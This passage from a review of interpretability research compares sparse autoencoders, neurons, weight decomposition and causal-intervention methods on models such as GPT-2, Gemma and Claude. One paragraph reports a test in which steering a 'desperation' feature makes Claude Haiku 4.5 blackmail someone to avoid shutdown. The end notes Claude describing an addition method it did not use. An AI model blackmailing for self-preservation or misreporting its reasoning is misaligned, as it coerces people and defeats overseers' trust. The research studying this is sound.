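The best reply to this objection comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 percent, but few entries were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

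The stable entries also matter more. The researchers removed random sets of stable entries and, because unstable entries are active less often, sets of unstable entries four times as large. Removing the stable entries still did much more damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable entries tended to respond to superficial patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11.3 percent for stable entries.

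Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries of different SAEs cover much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. This can happen, for example, when activations spread evenly over a plane, because any pair of perpendicular axes then describes them equally well. One SAE training run might produce axes pointing north and east, and another might produce axes pointing northeast and southeast. The network determines the plane, but the axes and any labels people attach to them depend on the training run.

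So most of what an SAE finds in GPT-2 does not depend on the random seed. This is less clear for Llama 3 8B, where the overlap between seeds was much lower. Finding a direction again with a different seed also cannot show that the network uses it, because every SAE in these studies learned from the same text and may have picked up patterns in that text.

### Readable features from random networks

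In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an SAE's readability comes from the text. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted words had activated each entry.

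In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word's usual starting vector, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores for this control were near chance. A random network can apparently pass on enough of its input's structure for an SAE to find readable entries. An entry active only on the word "the" is easy to describe correctly, even if the network has learned nothing.

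The trained and random networks did differ on another measure. In random networks, entries mostly responded to one word or a few, while in trained networks they responded to a wider variety of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore do not conclude that SAEs miss what trained models have learned, but their result shows that having readable entries does not prove an SAE has found learned features.

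Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the network. They began with artificial activations, so that they would know which directions an SAE should find. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Four SAE designs all reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.71, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is exact. But three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, mostly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43 percent. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, and another design found 3 out of 3,200. SAEs can therefore recover true features under favorable conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have.

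For the next test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. They froze the decoder's directions in one baseline and the encoder's in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table compares the scores of ordinary SAEs with those the researchers highlight for their baselines.

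| Test | Ordinary SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (FVE) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test is the most surprising because it involves intervention. For example, the experimenter copies some entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. A training procedure chooses which of the tens of thousands of entries to copy, so it can evidently find a combination that works even if no single entry stands for "country".

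However, some of the baselines are less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can learn a great deal. The close results in reconstruction and editing came from this SAE. When the decoder's directions stayed completely fixed, the FVE fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training clearly adds something, but several standard scores barely reflect it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

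### What the reconstruction leaves out

Another test replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the network predicts text. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", where 0 percent means the reconstruction does no better than replacing the activation with zeros, and 100 percent means the network predicts as well as before. In Leask and colleagues' study of GPT-2, the smallest dictionary recovered 91.5 percent and the largest 98.0 percent.

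These percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are, because they are measured against replacing a whole activation with zeros, which ruins the model. A commenter on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives the example of a model whose loss is 2 normally, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros. The reconstruction avoids 10 of the 11 points of loss that zeros add, or 91 percent. But the increase from 2 to 3 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word falls from about 13.5 to 5 percent. If the numbers for GPT-2 were similar, the best dictionary's 98 percent would still leave the loss about 0.2 higher than normal.

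Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases applies here too. An SAE could lose most of the information behind a rare behavior and still score well, and nobody has labeled what is in the error.

Researchers can at least keep the error from spoiling an experiment. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the entries from z to z′ and adding only the difference to the original activation:

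h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

If z′ equals z, the activation stays exactly the same. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction could change the output even if the experimenter edited no entries.

### Predicting, steering and mediating

Supporters of SAEs can point to many features that affect what a model does. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate three claims that people often confuse, using sentiment as an example. A feature may predict whether a text is positive. It may steer the model, so that strengthening it makes the model write more positively. A faithful account needs the third claim, that the feature mediates the model's own judgment, meaning the model uses it to decide whether a text is positive when nobody intervenes.

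There is plenty of evidence for steering. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, which Ronge and colleagues describe, researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering in Llama 3.1 with public SAEs, but found that it depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble telling apart features with similar themes. Their title, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, refers to a feature label that failed on closer inspection.

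SAE features are not always the best way to steer. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling which language a model answers in, where a direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Even successful steering does not prove that the steered feature mediates the model's normal behavior. The review describes an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

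Features that predict a behavior well may have little effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9 percent. Removing the feature that a standard search method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 percent. They chose this example afterward as an illustration, but their overall results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they used probes and gradients to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Probes were right in 17 to 35 percent of cases. They probably did worse than coin-flipping partly because a probe that reads only the last word predicts no change when a feature is active elsewhere.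 Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, were right in 91 to 97 percent of cases.

This helps the defense, because it means researchers can find entries with real effects by looking for effects directly. But a gradient does not explain why an entry has its effect. To explain that, researchers have to find out what later parts of the network do with the entry.

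Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work of this kind. It uses features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates part of the network's computation and can serve in a replacement model. When a Claude model answers a question about the color of grass, two features that both seem to mean "green" activate. The texts that activate them most look alike, and both features promote words for green. But weakening the first changes the answer to "Red", while weakening the second doesn't change it. The second feature connects to later features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colors. When the researchers asked for green's code instead, weakening that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

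The label "green" fitted both features but didn't show that the model used them differently. Their connections to later features led to better descriptions, which in turn led to a correct prediction about a new question. Anthropic then tried the method on ten groups of look-alike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates to identify it. The rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the most activating texts, which is the usual way of naming features. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the words that each feature promotes and its connections to later features, so it still made many mistakes.

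The same team studied several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognizes this as a test and refuses. Only one of the features connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The connections therefore identified a feature that can steer the model toward blackmail. To test whether it also mediates blackmail that a model chooses without steering, researchers would have to weaken the feature in such cases, leave the rest of the activation alone, and see whether the model still made the threat.

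## Whether neurons and weights are better units

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can split them into different features, and both leave some of the network's activity unexplained. Neurons avoid these problems because they are part of the network itself, so everyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons without training a second model. Many researchers still gave up on neurons because so many of them seemed to have no single meaning.

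In late 2026, several groups went back to using neurons as their units of analysis. On November 9, Neuronpedia, a site for browsing the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Other researchers look for units in the weights.

### Why researchers left neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one, in a small language model, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for readability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

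The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues had studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If a network spreads each feature over many neurons, researchers learn little from listing what activates one neuron, and have to find the features' directions first.

But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own word, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that is on for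 both. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons were still polysemantic.

### Rereading the old evidence

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his October 2026 essay a working hypothesis. It begins with the car-and-dog circuit in the image model InceptionV1. He and Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination. This is a serious objection to the superposition account, which requires a later part of the network to recover the stored feature. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

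Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron when they run out of neurons, since the smallest versions should then have had the most mixed neurons.

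*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an older image model, neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Clean neurons are therefore not a general property of neural networks. This is compatible with Cammarata's view, since he attributes much of the mess to architecture.

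Current language models use a slightly more complicated neuron than the one described earlier. It takes two readings of the incoming vector h and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here g and u are the neuron's weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g · h is very negative, SiLU's output is close to zero and the neuron is nearly off. Otherwise the activation a can be positive or negative, and researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

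These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the researcher includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but turned out to be predictions of the word "boat". The labeling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata himself treats the score as a rough guide.

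He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows new uses out of old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knew only the label "iy" would not have predicted the phrase, even though the connection is obvious from the neuron's history, and with enough intermediate steps almost any two inputs can seem related. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the opposite approach and splits a neuron's activity into several meanings. Its descriptions match the neurons' activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. A fair test of whether neurons are readable therefore has to check how well descriptions written in advance predict new activations.

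### Descriptions that predict

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, ran tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The Qwen model also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

They first checked how many neurons matter at once. In each layer and for each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 percent. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the typical probability of the correct next word from about 13.5 to 12.8 percent. Because this is an intervention, it shows that the model depends little on the weak activations on average, though some rare behaviors may still depend on them.

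Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by these connections into "modes", so a mode is a role in the computation and not just a kind of text. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

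Sorting activations into groups might make almost any direction look orderly, so the study includes random directions as baselines. If neurons do better than random directions, the network's own axes are special in some way, but that alone doesn't show that neurons are better than the directions a good SAE finds.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways. A judge model that had read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is unlikely to be about the neuron's topic, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation on each token where the neuron was strongly active. Replacing the real activations with these estimates repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the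 neuron. New text written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is the best evidence that the descriptions capture more than the examples they were based on, because the agents had never seen the new text.

Even so, all of this evidence comes from particular collections of text. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests that results might differ on other kinds, such as patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Jailbreaks matter most for safety, and they work by putting a model in situations its developers did not expect. testingthewaters adds that a useful explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading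 the prompt does.

### How many neurons one word takes

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 percent. The table shows the results for dense models, which have no router and run all their neurons on every token.

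| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still grows about twentyfold.

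The study also recalculated the original figure. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and counting that expert's neurons raises the share that their rule keeps from about 8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12 percent. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons look very selective on the tokens that the router sends them, but in two other mixture-of-experts models they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

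These counts are compatible with the finding that individual neurons are readable, but they revive Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size, because nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one word, even if each label is clear. The best reply is that researchers usually want to explain one behavior, such as why a model chose "Paris" over "Rome", and this may take far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits from input to output. So the large counts are not a reason to prefer SAEs. A small circuit could still leave out something important, and the work on weights described below gives reason to worry about this.

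### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most labels describe what activates a neuron, but the neuron's effect is much simpler to write down. A neuron with activation a adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's column of the MLP's second matrix. Because w is the same for every input, the neuron can only move the stream along one line, by varying amounts and in either direction.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, studied these output vectors. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron in Bricken and colleagues'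 calculation can be read the same way, since it always makes A's and B's words more likely.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens, which describes a vector by its average effect on what the model is likely to say later. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. But the J-lens describes vectors in words, so this figure covers only concepts that affect the model's choice of words.

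Shone and Dunlap also address two other reasons for abandoning neurons. Earlier work had suggested that models represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts had also seemed to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

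In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labeled examples detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that further training had given a model. Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start for someone who has no training data for the behavior they are studying.

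### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, whereas Cammarata's essay might seem to leave no room for it. Her main reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between features, that error correction would probably not be worthwhile, and that the stream has a much greater need for compression. The last reason is plausible given the sizes involved. The small language model in Goodfire's work on weights has four layers of 3,072 neurons each, so 12,288 neurons share a stream with only 768 dimensions.

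If Linsefors is right, each neuron could be easy to interpret while the connections between neurons remain hard to interpret. In the earlier example, three feature directions are spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. Suppose one neuron writes along the first direction and a later neuron reads along the second. The connection's strength is the dot product of the two directions, −½, so the first neuron appears to inhibit the later one. But when the second feature is absent, the later neuron's ReLU turns the −½ into zero, so the connection never has an effect if the two features never occur together.

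*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls connections like this "interference weights" when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Large ones can suggest a role that does not exist. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together. A wiring diagram taken directly from the weights would include all of these connections.

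### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to find the connections that do matter. Most methods in this debate split activations, which are intermediate results. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights, which produce those results. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

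Each part computes the dot product v · h, where h is the incoming vector, and outputs the vector u multiplied by the result. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

In each of the two small XOR networks, for example, the first matrix needs only one part. In network A, that part computes x − y and sends it to one neuron unchanged and to the other with its sign reversed. In network B, it computes x + y and sends it unchanged to both neurons. So the weights show that A subtracts its inputs while B adds them, a difference that the label "detects a difference" did not capture. In both networks the part spans two neurons, so neurons are not always the most natural pieces of a network.

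A large matrix can be split in countless ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts to have certain properties. The parts must add up to the original weights, with only a small remainder. Each should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary on any given input. The most distinctive requirement is that removing the unnecessary parts in any combination, wholly or partly, should not change the output much. Suppose one part adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so they might seem unnecessary in a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts together. Removing only one changes the score, which shows that both are in use. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training procedure searches for the ones that change the output most.

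They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. Just under 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts were used, and a token needed 205 on average. The next table shows how well the model predicted text with different selections of parts. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it predicted equally well.

| Parts left in the model | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
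|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary parts and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Necessary parts only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The necessary parts alone therefore behave like a model that has had much less training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10 percent, for GPT-4 with an SAE replacing a single layer. Their own decomposition replaces the matrices in every layer, but in a far smaller model.

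The method does better than SAEs at one of the tests from the previous section. Larger dictionaries tend to split features into narrower ones, but when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. We would expect this if the parts belong to the network rather than the method. The stable count also supports the argument of Linsefors, a co-author of the study, who notes that the method finds fewer parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. That argument depends on the quality of the decomposition, however, and at least one part still appears to be polysemantic.

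The method also has the advantage of covering attention, which has no neurons in the sense used here. Researchers usually study attention heads one at a time. One head in the second layer seemed to be responsible for attending to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behavior to an interaction between two parts that spread across several heads. When they removed that interaction, the heads that had strongly or moderately attended to recent tokens stopped doing so.

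### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown," the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her" and found one with six. It has two pathways that are easy to interpret. One carries femaleness from "princess" to the next position, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The same six parts also work for "The lady lost her crown."

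With only these parts in place, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. Scoring higher than the original model is already a bad sign, because the parts are supposed to explain what that model does. Bushnaq and colleagues then used a search procedure to turn some of the discarded parts back on. If the discarded parts were irrelevant, restoring any selection of them should not have mattered, but the search found a selection that lowered the probability to below 0.0005.

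A second set of 150 parts, chosen to withstand such searches, still gives "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of attack. It includes pathways like the two above, but also many other parts, some of which probably suppress competing words. Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain every part. They suspect that a large share of published circuits have the same flaw as the six-part account, because most researchers do not test whether the parts they left out are irrelevant.

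The 150-part account comes from a decomposition that breaks down when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. Its predictions diverge from the original model's by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that full resistance is even desirable, since a thorough search can exploit tiny effects that never matter in normal use, but they do not know how much resistance is enough. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tried dropping the requirements distinctive of this method, including removability, on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The parts became more readable and slightly less diverse. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the most readable parts may not be the most independent. The paper also questions whether fully independent parts can be found at all.

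Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, using the parts they had identified. They chose a part that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon, such as after a colon, and changed its output so that the model would predict "o". The edit worked, which is good evidence that they understood what the part does. But they had chosen an unusually convenient case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

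### What a native unit settles

A label for a neuron or a weight refers to a definite object, so two laboratories can check each other's claims about it. This is an advantage over SAE features that appear in one training run and not the next. The advantage is smaller for the parts of a weight matrix, because a training procedure has to find them, although they must add up to the network's own weights.

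The label is still a human description. "John" is a better label for Shone and Dunlap's neuron than a list of the texts that activate it, but people or language models wrote both, and either could fail on a new kind of input. A native unit also may not be the unit that the rest of the network uses. Later layers take their input from the residual stream, where the outputs of thousands of neurons have already been added together, and a later layer may depend on a sum to which no single neuron contributes much.

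Understanding a network's individual parts is also not enough to recover its algorithm. In network B, yes-or-no labels fit both neurons but give the wrong account of how they combine. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work. Their graphs record how strongly one part influences another on a particular sentence, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from a graph alone. This is like knowing which functions in a program call which others, and how often, without having their code.

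## Whether interventions single out one account

Researchers often look for the functions that connect a network's parts by proposing an algorithm, changing the network's internal states, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. A wrong proposal can fail this test, so passing it is stronger evidence than finding a label that fits an activation. But if several conflicting proposals pass, the experiments show that a state affects the output without showing which computation it belongs to.

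### Removing, adding and swapping

Guo and colleagues define three common ways to intervene on a feature. Ablation sets the feature to zero or to a reference average, steering adds a multiple of its direction, and patching replaces its value with the value from another prompt.

Ablation can show that a network needs a state, but a network may also do worse because it has lost something that every answer requires. Patching is more specific. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

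1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part, such as an MLP block.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If swapping part of a model's internal state between prompts about two landmarks changes the model's answer about location, that part probably carries something that matters for the location. It might be the landmark's identity, its city, or just the word "Paris". Asking who built each landmark would help to distinguish identity from city, because swapping the identity should change that answer too, while swapping the city should not.

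Patching is also known as an interchange intervention, especially when a researcher makes the same swap in a proposed algorithm and compares the results.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful account of a network's exact but unreadable arithmetic. Their answer is that changes to the algorithm and matching changes to the network must have matching results. Let i be a change to the network, ω(i) the matching change to the algorithm, and τ a mapping that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change,

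τ(result of running the network with change i) = result of running the algorithm with change ω(i)

For example, Network B, one of the two small XOR networks, has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. One candidate algorithm has two yes-or-no variables. P is true if at least one input is 1, Q is true if both are, and the answer is "yes" if P is true and Q is false. The mapping treats P as true when h₁ is above zero, Q as true when h₂ is above zero, and the answer as "yes" when the output is above zero. In each row below, the network runs on one input, sometimes with a hidden value taken from another.

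| x, y | Swap | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Network's answer | P | Q | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | none | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | true | true | no |
| 1, 1 | h₂ from (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | true | false | yes |
| 1, 0 | h₂ from (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | no | true | true | no |
| 0, 0 | h₁ from (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | true | false | yes |
| 0, 0 | h₂ from (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −2 | no | false | true | no |

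Swaps can produce only six combinations of hidden values, and the algorithm matches the network's output for all six. Its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two agree, is therefore 100 percent.

The same algorithm fails on network A, even though A has the same outputs. Both of A's hidden units are 0 for inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no mapping can recover from them whether P is true. Interventions can therefore distinguish two networks that behave identically.

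But the perfect score for network B depends on a coarse mapping. Any output above zero is translated as "yes", so the score is unaffected when the yes-or-no account gets the size of the output wrong, as it can. The exact account of B's steps also passes the test, so the test gives no reason to prefer it to the yes-or-no account.

In a trained network, the steps of an algorithm may not correspond to sets of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether they show the same relation. They do if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. When Geiger's group looked for this algorithm in a network that had learned the task, no sets of neurons corresponded to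 its steps. They found a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, so that each step corresponded to a combination of neurons.

Distributed alignment search trains a rotation of the model's activation space until swapping values along the rotated axes changes the output as the proposed algorithm implies. This can find variables that are spread across several neurons, but it also means researchers optimize the mapping for the same result they later cite as evidence.

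### From Dallas to Austin

Distributed alignment search requires someone to propose an algorithm first, and an attribution graph can suggest one. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

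An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to other features and to the answer. In one graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When researchers suppressed the Texas feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't easily explain this result on its own, but such a link could still exist alongside the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

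The Texas feature belongs to a replacement model, not to Claude itself. The replacement model is built with a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* explains how this works on the small version of GPT-2. The transcoder takes the input to each MLP and uses a few active features to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. Replacing every MLP's output with these predictions gives a model that is easier to read but not an exact copy. Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 features, and the resulting replacement model's predictions matched GPT-2's on only 59 percent of tokens.

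To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in, so that each MLP's output matches the original model's. These errors appear in the graph as unlabeled nodes, so a graph can reproduce the model's answer exactly while leaving part of the computation unexplained. Each graph also covers only one prompt and takes a lot of human effort to make, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

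That paper still treats the Dallas experiment as the best available standard. The features came from the transcoder, but Claude itself produced the answer "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented Claude's computation, many of the effects it predicted would probably not have appeared in Claude. The experiment is therefore good evidence for an intermediate state that works like "Texas", but weaker evidence for the way the transcoder divides up the computation around that state.

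Goodfire's study is a reason for caution about those divisions. GPT-2 can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and Hanna and colleagues had already traced this ability to MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Some of the transcoder's features looked similar to those neurons, but others looked more like special cases. One affected the prediction only when the starting year ended in 11, another promoted years such as 62 even when the war began in 90, and a third favored smaller numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones.

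GPT-2 may use both a general comparison and many special cases, or the transcoder may have broken one comparison into pieces. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt and did not test these possibilities with interventions. Goodfire suggests that combining results from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude uses a similar collection of shortcuts to add two-digit numbers. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one route estimates the answer while another works out its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

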